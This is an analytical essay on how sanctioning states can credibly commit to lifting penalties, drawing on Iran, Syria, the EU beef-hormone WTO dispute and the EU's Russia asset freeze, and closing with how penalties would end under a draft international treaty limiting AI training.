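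In September Araghchi proposed a seven-day plan to reopen the strait if the United States accepted Iran's conditions. Press TV's *Pezeshkian* (2026) reported that by October Pezeshkian wanted Washington to lift sanctions and stop its threats before any talks, because it had attacked Iran twice during negotiations. On 31 October Araghchi told Al Jazeera that Iran's conditions included lifting the sanctions imposed since the memorandum and reducing American forces in the region, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iran Names Its Nuclear Deal Terms* (2026).

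Araghchi made a fairly modest demand on sanctions, asking for a return to the position of June. Trump could meet most of it alone, except for what the Graham Act had added in September.

The two sides were no closer in November. Baghaei said talks could resume within two days, but only after the United States had lifted its sanctions and blockade and the war had ended on all fronts, as EconoTimes' *Iran Demands End to Sanctions, Blockade and Fighting Before U.S. Talks* (2026) reported. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called some of Iran's demands "outrageous and ridiculous", according to Inquisitr's *Iran's Esmaeil Baghaei says talks require end to sanctions and fighting* (2026). The United States wanted the strait open and concessions on the nuclear programme.

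At a conference in Doha on 5 December, Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) also quoted an Iranian naval commander as saying that only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. The next day, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reported an interview in which Araghchi said that the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting its seven demands, or by taking confidence-building steps that would let technical talks begin. He added that Iran was ready for both war and diplomacy.

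According to the earlier inequality, a target that puts the chance of relief after compliance (r) close to zero will want relief in advance. A demand for relief before talks may reflect that doubt, though it may also be a way of avoiding talks. Washington has a similar worry, because if it lifts the blockade first, it loses much of its means of getting the strait reopened.

### Fifteen months of relief for Syria

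American sanctions on Syria had built up since 1979, when the United States put the country on its first list of state sponsors of terrorism. The harshest were in the Caesar Syria Civilian Protection Act of 2019, which exposed foreign companies to sanctions if they did significant business with Bashar al-Assad's government or helped it to rebuild.

Rebels led by Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), once al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, overthrew Assad in December 2024. The group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The new rulers therefore faced both the sanctions on Assad's state and the terrorism sanctions on their own movement. American officials lifted these sanctions in stages.

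| Date | Step | What still restricted business |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Trump announces in Riyadh that he will lift the sanctions | Everything; the law had not changed |
| 23 May 2025 | OFAC issues Syria General License 25, and the State Department waives Caesar Act sanctions for 180 days | All the sanctions stayed in law |
| 30 June 2025 | Trump signs an order ending the Syria sanctions programme from the next day, but keeps sanctions on Assad and his associates | The Caesar Act and the terrorism listings |
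| 8 July 2025 | The State Department revokes one of HTS's two terrorist designations | The Caesar Act, the other HTS designation and the terrorism list |
| 18 December 2025 | Trump signs the law that repeals the Caesar Act | The other HTS designation and the terrorism list |
| 24 August 2026 | The State Department takes Syria off the terrorism list and ends the other HTS designation | Sanctions on particular people, and some export controls |

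OFAC could have revoked General License 25, the first legal step in Syria's sanctions relief, as easily as General License X, which Iran received a year later. But General License 25 had no expiry date, and the administration used it to allow trade while working on more lasting measures.

Companies still needed General License 25 after Congress repealed the Caesar Act. HTS had a role in Syria's government, so dealing with a ministry without permission could be illegal as long as the group remained on a terrorism list. OFAC revoked the licence on 24 August 2026 because nobody needed it any more. On the same day, it suspended the two Iranian licences.

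The European Union also lifted its economic sanctions on Syria in May 2025, and that November the UN Security Council removed Sharaa from its terrorism sanctions list, with 14 votes in favour and China abstaining. No permanent member was prepared to use its veto, so Syria avoided the problem that Iran had with its UN sanctions.

### The conditions in the repeal

Congress repealed the Caesar Act through the defence authorisation act, which passes every year, so the repeal did not have to pass as a separate bill. Separate bills to free Kazakhstan from the Jackson–Vanik amendment have failed for two decades.

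The repeal came with a requirement that the president report to Congress within 90 days and then every 180 days for four years. Each report must certify whether Syria's government is, among other things, fighting Islamic State, removing foreign fighters from senior posts, protecting minorities and avoiding unprovoked attacks on its neighbours. If two reports in a row lack a favourable certification, the law suggests considering sanctions on individuals.

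That is much weaker than snapback, because a bad report would worry investors but would not bring back the Caesar Act or make an existing contract illegal. As with any repeal, the main remaining risk was a new presidential order.

Regional investors showed interest early. In May 2025 a group led by a Qatari company agreed to invest $7 billion in Syrian power plants, and in July Saudi Arabia announced deals worth more than $6 billion. Many of these agreements were preliminary, so they are evidence that companies expected relief to last, but not of how much they later spent.

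Banks were slower. In November 2025 Syria's central bank sent its first message to the Federal Reserve in more than a decade, but an ordinary foreign bank still had reasons to hold back. Syria was on the American terrorism list, and the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards was still monitoring it closely. In August 2026 three American departments issued an updated guide to the relief, which suggests that many companies were still unsure what the law allowed. Some banks and companies probably kept avoiding legal business with Syria after the sanctions ended.

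### A new government, not a compliant one

The Syrian case is weak evidence of whether the United States rewards targets that comply. Assad did not meet the demands behind the sanctions, and an armed rebellion overthrew him. Trump also announced the relief before Sharaa's government had done most of what Washington wanted from it, such as expelling foreign militants and establishing relations with Israel. A ruler under sanctions could reasonably conclude that they will end once he loses power.

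The law on the terrorism list makes a similar distinction. A president can remove a country without a waiting period after a fundamental change in its leadership and policies, if the new government does not support terrorism and promises not to. A government that stays in power must follow the slower procedure that Libya followed.

Syria is better evidence of how fast the United States can lift sanctions when few people want to keep them. Congress repealed the Caesar Act seven months after Trump's announcement, a small fraction of the time it took to lift the Jackson–Vanik restrictions on Russia. After Assad fell, many of the Syrian Americans who had campaigned for the Caesar Act campaigned for its repeal, and Saudi Arabia and Turkey pressed Trump to lift the sanctions.

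Iran has no comparable support in Washington. The sanctions on Iran come from several laws and serve several purposes, and its opponents in Congress still have their reasons for wanting them. Congress's procedures would allow it to repeal those laws as quickly as it repealed the Caesar Act, but nine months after that repeal it extended the Iran Sanctions Act for five years.

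## Trade retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The United States decided for itself when to lift and reimpose its sanctions on Iran and Syria, but a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) needs permission before penalising another member. The penalty may not exceed a set amount and must end once the target complies. Even so, after the European Union (EU) claimed in 2003 to have complied in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, it waited five years for a ruling, which did not settle whether it had complied.

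### How a member gets permission to retaliate

Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, a panel hears a complaint that a member has broken the trade rules, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the ruling unless they all agree to reject it, which the winner has no reason to do. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to change its law, normally fifteen months at most.

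If the loser misses the deadline, the two sides discuss compensation. After twenty days without agreement, the winner may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports above the level the winner had promised. The WTO calls this suspending concessions. Members can refuse the request only by consensus, so the loser cannot block it.

Under Article 22.4, the retaliation must be "equivalent" to the trade the winner has lost. If the target disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and the winner may not retaliate until they have finished. Neither side can appeal. Under Article 22.8, retaliation "shall be temporary" and must stop once the target has removed the offending measure or remedied the harm in some other way, or once the two sides have settled. Article 23 forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules.

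In principle, this removes several reasons to doubt a promise of relief. The permission covers one dispute, so the sanctioning state cannot use the same penalty to pursue unrelated grievances, and it cannot raise the penalty later to get more. But a capped penalty may be too small to persuade the target to comply. Tijmes's *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* finds that WTO rulings treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but generally prioritize restoring the balance of trade concessions when they address its amount.

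### The price of a beef ban

The EU banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained and won in February 1998. The EU had produced studies suggesting the hormones carried a general risk of cancer, but none that assessed the particular risk from treated meat. It had until 13 May 1999 to comply. The day before, it told the WTO that it could not yet lift the ban and wanted to study the first results of a new risk assessment.

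The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, while the EU put the harm at no more than $53.3 million. The WTO's *European Communities* (1999) held that the EU had to show that the American figure was too high, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. But the United States had to explain how it had reached the figure, since it alone held some of the data. The arbitrators then estimated how much beef and offal American firms would have sold without the EU's ban, subtracted what they did sell, and arrived at $116.8 million a year. For Canada, they arrived at 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year. In an earlier dispute over bananas, arbitrators had cut an American claim from $520 million to $191.4 million.

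The cap limited the value of the trade affected, and the United States could choose the goods. It had submitted a list covering about $918 million of imports, from which it would pick enough to reach the cap. On 29 July 1999 it began charging 100 per cent duties on the chosen goods, and Canada followed on 1 August.

These sums were small for the EU, so S in the earlier inequality was low. A government that cared a good deal about the ban would have kept it even if relief were certain (r = 1). The EU's refusal to lift the ban is therefore poor evidence of whether the EU trusted Article 22.8.

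### A new directive with the same ban

The EU commissioned seventeen studies, and in September 2003 it replaced the old directive with one that banned oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, until better evidence was available. Treated beef stayed out of Europe, but the EU argued that it had complied because the 1998 ruling had faulted it for lacking a proper risk assessment and it now had one. It notified the WTO on 27 October 2003 and said that the duties were no longer justified. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept the duties in place.

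The two sides then argued about who should take the question to a panel. Article 21.5 provides a faster procedure for compliance disputes, in which the original panel, if available, should report within 90 days. According to the WTO (2003), the EU asked the United States and Canada that December to start this procedure, but they preferred further discussions. They had little reason to hurry while the duties stayed in place. The EU did not want to bring a case about its own law. It later said that the United States had also turned down arbitration.

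In November 2004 the EU opened a new dispute over the duties. The panel began in February 2005 and reported in March 2008, although the rules allow nine months at most. It found that the United States and Canada had broken the rules by judging for themselves whether the new directive complied, but it also found that the directive did not comply. The EU, the United States and Canada all appealed.

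### Who has to prove compliance

The EU argued that it had "removed" the offending measure, in the words of Article 22.8, by repealing the old directive, and that the WTO should presume that a new measure adopted in good faith complied with the ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in its October 2008 report, *United States* (2008). Repeal is not enough if the replacement has the same fault, because a target could otherwise escape a penalty by passing the same ban again. The Appellate Body was willing to presume that the EU had acted in good faith, but not that the new measure complied, because a government can try to comply and fail.

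If the two sides disagree about whether the target has complied, the duties continue until a WTO proceeding settles the question. If the target wins, the permission to retaliate lapses without a vote by the members.

The Appellate Body also held that either side could start the Article 21.5 procedure and that both had a duty to seek a ruling on whether the EU had complied. The EU had objected that it could hardly name the rules its own law broke, that the other side might not take part (the United States had stayed away from a similar case over bananas), and that the panel could not order anyone to lift duties. The Appellate Body replied that the EU need only claim to have corrected the faults identified in the original ruling, that an absent opponent would risk losing, and that a finding of compliance would by itself end the permission to retaliate.

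It then divided the burden of proof between the two sides, reasoning that neither would want to start a case if whoever started it had to prove everything. The table also includes the earlier stage at which arbitrators set the penalty.

| Question | Who has to prove it | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proposed penalty larger than the harm? | The target | The sanctioning state has to wait |
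| Has the new measure corrected the faults in the original ruling? | The target, by describing the measure clearly and explaining how it corrects them | The penalty continues |
| Does the new measure break WTO rules in some other way? | The sanctioning state | The penalty continues |

Under the last row, the sanctioning state can make some new demands, because a replacement that breaks a different rule also justifies keeping the penalty. But it may not reopen points it lost the first time, and ordinarily may not raise points it could have raised then.

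Delay therefore helps the target before retaliation begins and the sanctioning state afterwards. The latter is defensible, because by the time a member may retaliate it has gone through as many as eight stages of litigation, and it would be odd if the target could undo all of that by announcing that it had complied. Susan Schwab, the US Trade Representative, welcomed the ruling because targets "must do more than simply claim compliance", according to Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute*. But the delay also harms a target that has complied. At the permitted rate, the duties covered about $580 million of trade between the EU's notification and the ruling. Because the duties remained lawful throughout, the EU would presumably have had no claim to compensation even if it had complied from the start.

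The Appellate Body did not decide whether the EU had complied. It threw out the panel's findings on the science, partly because two of the panel's experts had ties to an international committee whose assessments the EU disputed, and it could not complete the analysis itself. The parties had accepted that the WTO should judge compliance, but they still disagreed about which scientists should advise it. The Appellate Body recommended that both sides start the Article 21.5 procedure without delay. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* describes the result as a mixed ruling that let the United States keep its sanctions and the EU keep its ban.

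### A settlement without a verdict

The two sides settled before any compliance panel had ruled. In January 2009 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced a new list of goods, with higher tariffs on some of them, and the EU accused it of escalating the dispute. In May the two sides signed a memorandum that left the ban in place. According to USTR, the EU would admit duty-free 20,000 tonnes a year of beef raised without growth hormones. For the first three years the United States could keep its existing duties but would not impose the new ones. In a second phase, the quota would rise to 45,000 tonnes and the United States would lift all the duties.

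The duties ended earlier than planned because an American importer, Gilda Industries, sued to recover what it had paid. US trade law ends retaliation of this kind after four years unless the industry that benefits asks to continue it. In 2010 an appeals court held that the duties had lapsed on 29 July 2007, more than a year before the Appellate Body ruled that the United States could keep them. The notice by USTR (2011) ended the remaining duties in May 2011. By then the United States had reduced the trade the duties covered from $116.8 million to $37.8 million a year, partly in response to the litigation, and Gilda received a refund, according to eFeedLink (2011).

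A domestic sunset clause and a company with money at stake thus ended the retaliation, which the EU had failed to do at the WTO. But the EU could not have counted on this. USTR wrote in the same notice that it still had the WTO's permission to retaliate and was choosing not to, because the memorandum was working.

The memorandum worked well for American farmers at first. USTR estimated that they shipped $212 million of beef under the quota in the year to July 2013, nearly four times their exports in the year before the deal. But other countries could also use the quota and came to fill a substantial part of it. In December 2016 the American beef industry asked for the duties back. USTR's *Determination Not To Reinstate Action in Connection With the European Union's Measures* (2019) records that the EU then agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States from January 2020.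 USTR dropped the plan to retaliate but again noted that it still had permission.

The United States could therefore still use a permission from 1999 as leverage twenty years later. The 2019 deal was arguably a "mutually satisfactory solution", which would end the permission under Article 22.8, but the United States evidently disagrees. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* still lists the original case as "Pending".

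Because nobody ruled that the EU had complied, the dispute did not test whether the United States would have obeyed such a ruling. The stakes were also unusually low, since two rich trading partners were arguing over a small part of their trade and each could tolerate years of uncertainty. A government that suspected a rival of secretly rebuilding a weapon would be much less willing to wait.

### No one to hear appeals

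The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Three members must sit on each case, and the United States has blocked all new appointments. Under Article 16.4, the WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so an appeal that nobody can hear stops the case indefinitely.

A sanctioning state can undermine Article 22.8 by appealing. If a panel finds today that a target has complied, the permission to retaliate lapses only once the members adopt that finding, and an appeal can prevent its adoption. A member that has broken the rules can likewise appeal the first ruling against it and so never face authorised retaliation. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but this arrangement does not bind the United States, which has not joined it.

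On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused, arguing that the body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would let a finding of compliance take effect but would mean giving up appeals. The agenda for the October meeting listed eight rulings that the losing members had still not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

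Brazil's complaint concerns American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States imposed them after investigations under its own trade law and says they address harmful Brazilian policies. Brazil says they violate WTO rules, including those on settling disputes. No arbitrator has capped the duties, and because the WTO never authorised them, no permission would lapse if Brazil gave the United States what it wants.

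## What the cases share and which commitments held

The table compares the cases so far. Libya and Iran each appear twice because they faced separate demands under separate terms.

| Case | Demand | Who judged compliance | Who could lift the sanctions | Did relief come, and when? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1986–91 | Five steps against apartheid | The US president | The US president | Yes, within weeks of the last step | Yes |
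| Soviet Union and Russia, 1974–2012 | Free emigration | The US president | The president for a year at a time, Congress for good | Yearly relief from 1992; permanent relief 18 years after the finding of full compliance | Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarmament | The UN Security Council | The Council, where the United States had a veto | No | – |
| Libya, Lockerbie, 1992–2003 | Suspects, compensation, an end to terrorism | The Security Council | The Council | Suspension on the suspects' arrival; full relief a month after the settlement | Until the 2011 uprising |
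| Libya, weapons, 2003–06 | An end to banned weapons programmes | The United States and Britain | The US president | Most of it within nine months | Until the 2011 uprising |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Limits on its nuclear programme | UN nuclear inspectors | The Council, the EU and the US president | Yes, six months after the deal | American relief for 28 months, UN and EU relief until 2025 |
| Iran, 2026 memorandum | Safe shipping and talks | Nobody agreed | The US Treasury | Yes, five days after the signing | 15 days |
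| Syria, 2025–26 | Various, of two successive governments | The US president | The president, and Congress for one law | First licence in ten days, repeal in seven months | Yes, so far |
| EU beef ban, 1999–2011 | Admit the beef or justify the ban | WTO panels | The United States, or a WTO finding of compliance | Over seven years after the EU said it had complied | Yes, though the United States says it may still retaliate |

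Relief usually came fastest when one official could both judge compliance and lift the sanctions, and wanted to lift them. It came slowly or not at all when supporters of relief first had to win a vote or a ruling. Syria is an exception, because Congress repealed a harsh law within months. Hardly anyone opposed that repeal, so requiring a vote seems to slow or block relief mainly when somebody wants to stop it.

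How long relief lasted had little to do with how fast it came. Relief has lasted in South Africa and Syria, where the old government had fallen or was giving up power, so little remained of the original dispute. Libya and Iran kept their rulers, and their relief ended because of a new conflict in Libya's case and a new American president in Iran's. The beef case is again an exception because relief has lasted even though the EU never lifted its ban.

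Legal devices rarely made an unwilling government give relief or keep it in place. The clearest exception is the American sunset clause in the beef dispute, which cost the US government duties it believed it could still collect.

These cases cannot give a success rate. Eight of the nine rows show some relief, but the cases were chosen because they are instructive and well documented, and they exclude targets that refused from the start. The United States was also a sanctioning state in every row. Hudáková and colleagues similarly found some success in ten of their eleven cases, but they had chosen cases in which governments eased sanctions.

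### Termination, and the risk that the target cheats

Terminating a sanction instead of waiving it mainly strengthens the target's belief that relief will last. The 2015 Iran deal allows a rough comparison, because the EU terminated its economic sanctions on the same day that the United States waived most of its own, in return for the same concessions. European relief lasted more than nine years, and American relief 28 months. Legal form explains only part of the difference, since European governments also wanted to keep the deal.

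Terminating sanctions often requires votes that the government making the promise does not have, so a target that insists on termination may get no relief at all. A compromise is to waive the sanctions at once and repeal them later. The gap between waiver and repeal was seven months in Syria. In the Iranian deal it was to be eight years, which left time for two American presidential elections.

A sanctioning state has good reason to worry about permanent relief, because a target that no longer fears sanctions may go back to what it was doing. Hudáková and colleagues describe five cases in which easing sanctions brought only temporary gains. They blame a loss of political will in the sanctioning state for two (Cuba and Iran) and in the target for three (the Taliban, Belarus and Myanmar). They count only Haiti as a complete failure. In 1993 the Security Council suspended its sanctions there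 after the military rulers agreed to let the elected president return. The rulers did not, and the Council restored the sanctions within two months.

These cases are a strong argument against irreversible relief. But the danger of reversible relief to an honest target depends largely on who decides whether the target has cheated.

Suppose three governments can each restore the embargo on Marenia by alleging a breach, and each has a 3 per cent chance a year of doing so for its own reasons. The combined risk is nearly 9 per cent a year. In the earlier model, with relief worth 5 a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the relief is then worth about 36 in total. Marenia values its missile plant at 40, so it refuses. Now suppose the embargo can return only after inspectors find a breach, and that they wrongly find one in one year out of a hundred. The relief is then worth about 83, so Marenia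 accepts.

Waiting for a neutral finding can be slow. UN snapback could take as little as 65 days, whereas the beef dispute went on for years without a verdict on compliance. A cheating target can also refuse to let inspectors in. The agreement could set a deadline for the inspectors and count a refusal of access as a breach. It could also allow limited restrictions during the inspection, which would still harm an honest target, but much less than the full embargo would.

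Requiring a neutral finding of noncompliance before sanctions return would probably not have stopped Britain, France and Germany from restoring the UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, since Iran was far over the limits on enriched uranium. It would not have helped Iran in 2018 either, because the United States restored its own sanctions under its own laws and did not need the UN procedure. Such a requirement protects a target only if each sanctioning state also accepts it for its national sanctions.

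### Written conditions and outside judges

Written conditions mainly strengthen the belief that relief will come at all, as they did for South Africa. Rosenberg and Tama recommend that American officials set out a credible path off the sanctions list for everyone they put on it. They report that some Russians changed their business ties after 2014 to get sanctions lifted, although Russia itself did not concede. A person or firm can often meet such conditions more easily than a government can.

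Conditions can be vague or leave room for punishment on new grounds, and they can also go out of date. Hudáková and colleagues suggest that a sanctioning state whose goals have changed should end the old sanctions and impose new ones with new goals, as the Security Council did with Liberia. A target that had just complied would take little comfort from this, but it would at least know what the new sanctions were for.

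Someone still has to decide whether the target has met the conditions. An outside judge helps most if relief follows from the judge's report without another vote. In 1998 the Security Council voted in advance to suspend its sanctions on Libya once the secretary-general reported that the two Lockerbie suspects had arrived in the Netherlands. In 2015 it voted in advance to end its earlier resolutions on Iran once it received the nuclear inspectors' report. In both cases relief came on time, because no permanent member had a second chance to use its veto. The inspectors in Iraq could only advise the Council, which then had to agree that Iraq had complied.

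The Libyan and Iranian reports concerned facts that an outsider could check, such as whether two men had landed or how many centrifuges were running. No inspector could have certified that South Africa was negotiating in good faith without making a political judgement. Outside verification protects sanctions relief only if the relief depends on the findings. Inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying until the United States withdrew, but American law did not make the waivers depend on those reports.

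### Sanctions that expire unless governments renew them

When sanctions expire by default, the opponents of relief have to win a vote to keep them. Until 2026 the EU's sanctions on Russia over Ukraine worked this way and required unanimous renewal every six months. No government used its vote to end them, but each could ask for something in return for its consent.

The arrangement began to change in late 2025, when governments were discussing a loan to Ukraine based on the Russian central bank assets that the EU had frozen in 2022. Most of these assets are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that some feared a veto at the next renewal would force the EU to return the assets to Russia. On 12 December the governments adopted a separate ban on transferring them under an emergency clause, Article 122 of an EU treaty. The clause requires only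 a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population (SIEPS 2025).

*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) has no expiry date. It is to end when Russia has stopped its war, has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the ban every year. The table compares the two rules for the central bank's assets.

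| | Renewal every six months | The December 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| If the governments cannot agree | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| Who can end it | Any one government, by refusing to renew | A qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who can keep it | All 27 governments together | The Commission, or at least four governments with more than 35 per cent of the population |

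A single government friendly to Russia can therefore no longer end the freeze alone, and a small group of governments that wants to keep the assets frozen can block their release. The regulation requires the governments to wind down the ban once Russia has met the conditions, but it sets no deadline, appoints no outside judge to decide whether Russia has met them, and gives no figure for the reparations.

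Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the regulation is really foreign policy and exceeds the EU's powers under Article 122. It adds that the assets serve as security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which gives the EU a financial reason to keep them frozen. The Russian central bank has asked an EU court to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). If the bank wins, the freeze will presumably depend on unanimous renewals again.

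The EU's other sanctions on Russia still need unanimous renewal, but less often. In June 2026 the governments renewed the economic sanctions until 31 July 2027, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, reported that this was the first renewal for a full year and that a change of government in Hungary had made it possible. It added that the earlier rule of renewing every six months had left room for blackmail.

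The renewal of sanctions on individuals and firms that September was a good example. France and Slovakia held out, and the ambassadors could agree to extend the sanctions by only one week (Euronews, *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal*, 2026). France wanted the billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the list as part of a prisoner release with Azerbaijan (Euronews, *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request*, 2026). Latvia strongly opposed removing him and another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman (The Brussels Times, *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs*, 2026). The governments eventually removed both men and renewed the remaining listings for three years.

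Ireland, which was chairing the governments' meetings, praised the "durability and predictability" of the new arrangement, according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* (2026). The arrangement made the sanctions more durable but did not make relief easier to predict. Usmanov's release from the list depended on a prisoner deal with a third country, so Russia learned little from it about what it would gain by ending the war.

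Expiry by default has a more basic weakness as a promise because it helps a target that waits as much as one that complies. The earlier inequality depends on q + r − 1, where q is the chance of sanctions after defiance and r is the chance of relief after compliance. Suppose an expiry date raises r from 0.5 to 0.7 but also lowers q from 0.9 to 0.7. The expression equals 0.4 in both cases, so the target has no more reason to comply than before. A better rule would end the sanctions on a set date unless an outside body found that the target had not complied. Opponents of relief would then need evidence of noncompliance, and the target could not get relief just by waiting.

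### Paying in instalments

In a staged exchange, each side gives up a little at a time. If Marenia closes its plant in four equal steps and gets a quarter of its relief after each, it loses 10 instead of 40 if the sanctioning state breaks its promise at the first step. The sanctioning state also risks less, and each side has a reason to keep its word as long as more is to come. Staging therefore mainly strengthens the belief that the next instalment will arrive, and does less to assure the last one, when neither side has anything further to lose.

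Hudáková and colleagues credit partial suspensions of sanctions with helping peace processes in Angola and the former Yugoslavia. The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea went less well, though it offered mostly rewards rather than sanctions relief. North Korea stopped producing plutonium and let inspectors return. In exchange, it was to receive fuel oil, new reactors less suited to making bombs, and the first steps towards diplomatic relations.

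*Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes how both sides fell short. The United States delivered the oil late, partly because Republicans in Congress disliked the deal, and the reactors ran far behind schedule. North Korea kept its promise on plutonium but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, soon after the secret programme came to light.

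As the framework shows, each step in a staged exchange gives opponents another chance to stop it. If each of four steps has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that all four do is only about 66 per cent. Some concessions also cannot be split into steps. Libya could not hand over a suspect in stages, and a government that reveals one secret laboratory has in effect revealed that it was lying.

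Escrow, in which a third party holds money or goods until someone meets a condition, can reassure a side that has to go first. In the Lockerbie settlement, the target put up the money, which gave the victims' families a reason to support relief. A sanctioning state could also deposit money for the target before the target concedes anything, which would make the target more confident that relief will come.

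Escrow is only as reliable as whoever holds the deposit, as Iran found when Qatar blocked its oil money in 2023. A target under American sanctions would want a holder that does not depend on the dollar or on American protection, and few large banks qualify. A deadline can also cause an escrow to fail, as it did with the last Lockerbie payment.

### Compensation and reversible concessions

None of the agreements in the table required the United States to pay anything if it withdrew relief. Such a payment would strengthen the belief that relief will last, and it might not need to be very large. In the earlier model, with its discount rate d and yearly chance of reversal h, a payment C when relief ends raises the value of the arrangement from s / (d + h) to

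(s + hC) / (d + h)

With s at 5, d at 5 per cent and h at 25 per cent, relief without compensation is worth about 17 to Marenia, which values its plant at 40. A payment of 28 raises the value of relief to 40, so any larger payment would make relief worth more than the plant. A payment of s/d, here 100, would remove the risk entirely because Marenia would be equally well off whenever relief ended.

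The calculation holds only if the compensation is actually paid. A government that has just broken one promise can break another, so the money would have to sit in escrow from the start, out of its reach. Legislators would also have to set aside money for an adversary, which few would want to defend at an election. And Marenia might provoke the sanctioning state in order to collect, so compensation, like reimposition, needs a neutral finding on who broke the agreement. Current practice is closer to the opposite, since the EU's regulation on the Russian assets bars Russia from collecting compensation for the ban, even if a court or arbitrator awards it.

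A target can protect itself without anyone putting up money by making its concession as easy to reverse as the relief. Suppose Marenia can reopen its plant on the day the embargo returns. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a plant worth 40 in total is worth 2 a year, so Marenia gains a net 3 a year for as long as relief lasts. It should accept the deal no matter how likely relief is to end, because it can never end up worse off than before. In practice, reopening takes time and money, and an enemy may bomb the plant while it stands idle.

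Iran's sealing of centrifuges in 2015 was a concession it could reverse. But a sanctioning state will probably offer only equally temporary relief in return, as in the Islamabad memorandum of 2026, and temporary relief does not bring back investors. Some concessions, such as handing over a suspect or revealing a secret, cannot be reversed. For those, a target should ask for money in escrow or relief delivered in advance.

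### No legislature can bind its successors

A later government can undo any of these commitments. A legislature can repeal an ordinary law that an earlier one passed, including a law that promises never to restore a sanction. A treaty is harder to abandon, but governments do withdraw from treaties, and in American law a later act of Congress can override one. Autocrats are no better at binding their successors, who can usually break a promise with fewer people to object.

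Reddie and Walker (2025), in *Between Power and Promise*, argue that the American withdrawal from the Iran deal damaged trust in any later agreement because it showed that one administration can change terms another had settled. Rosenberg and Tama advise officials to consult congressional leaders while negotiating relief. This might have helped in some cases, but those leaders can also lose the next election.

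A government can still make it slower and more expensive for a successor to break the promise. If the legislature repeals the sanctions law, the successor must win a vote to restore it, and a promise of compensation means the successor must pay if it reimposes sanctions. Trade can also build domestic support for relief, as it did when American exporters wanted the Jackson–Vanik restrictions on Russia lifted. American sanctions relief for Iran lacked this support because the 2015 deal kept most American companies out of the Iranian market, so few of them had anything to lose when relief ended.

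A later government in the sanctioning state has the least power over relief that the target has already used. If Marenia sells oil for three years and builds its export terminal with the proceeds, a new embargo can stop further sales but cannot recover the money. Early relief is the best answer to doubts about later governments, but it is also the most useful to a target that plans to cheat. A sanctioning state will therefore want something equally hard to reverse in return, such as the removal of enriched uranium from the country.

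## How enforcers of AI agreements could commit to lifting penalties

No international agreement limiting AI training is in force, so no government has had to decide when to lift a penalty under one. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, mainly because they fear that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. Most of the proposals limit training, in which specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, or weights, until the model performs well. They usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A very large run needs thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count.

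*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

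### How penalties end in the proposals

Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects another of cheating asks it for an explanation, which is due within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can find a violation and choose among several penalties. The harshest are "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

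| Penalty | What ends it under Articles XI and XII |
|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or limits on AI work | No stated condition or date |
| Surrender of AI hardware | No provision for returning it |
| Sanctions | No stated condition or date |
| Protective Actions | Certification that the activity has stopped, verified surrender or destruction of the chips, or a decision by the acting state that the threat is over |

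The draft has better terms for ending the use of force than for ending sanctions. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish the conditions for stopping and commit to stop when the target meets them. This requirement is a sensible way to keep governments from misusing force, but most violators would face sanctions first, since Article XII treats force as a last resort.

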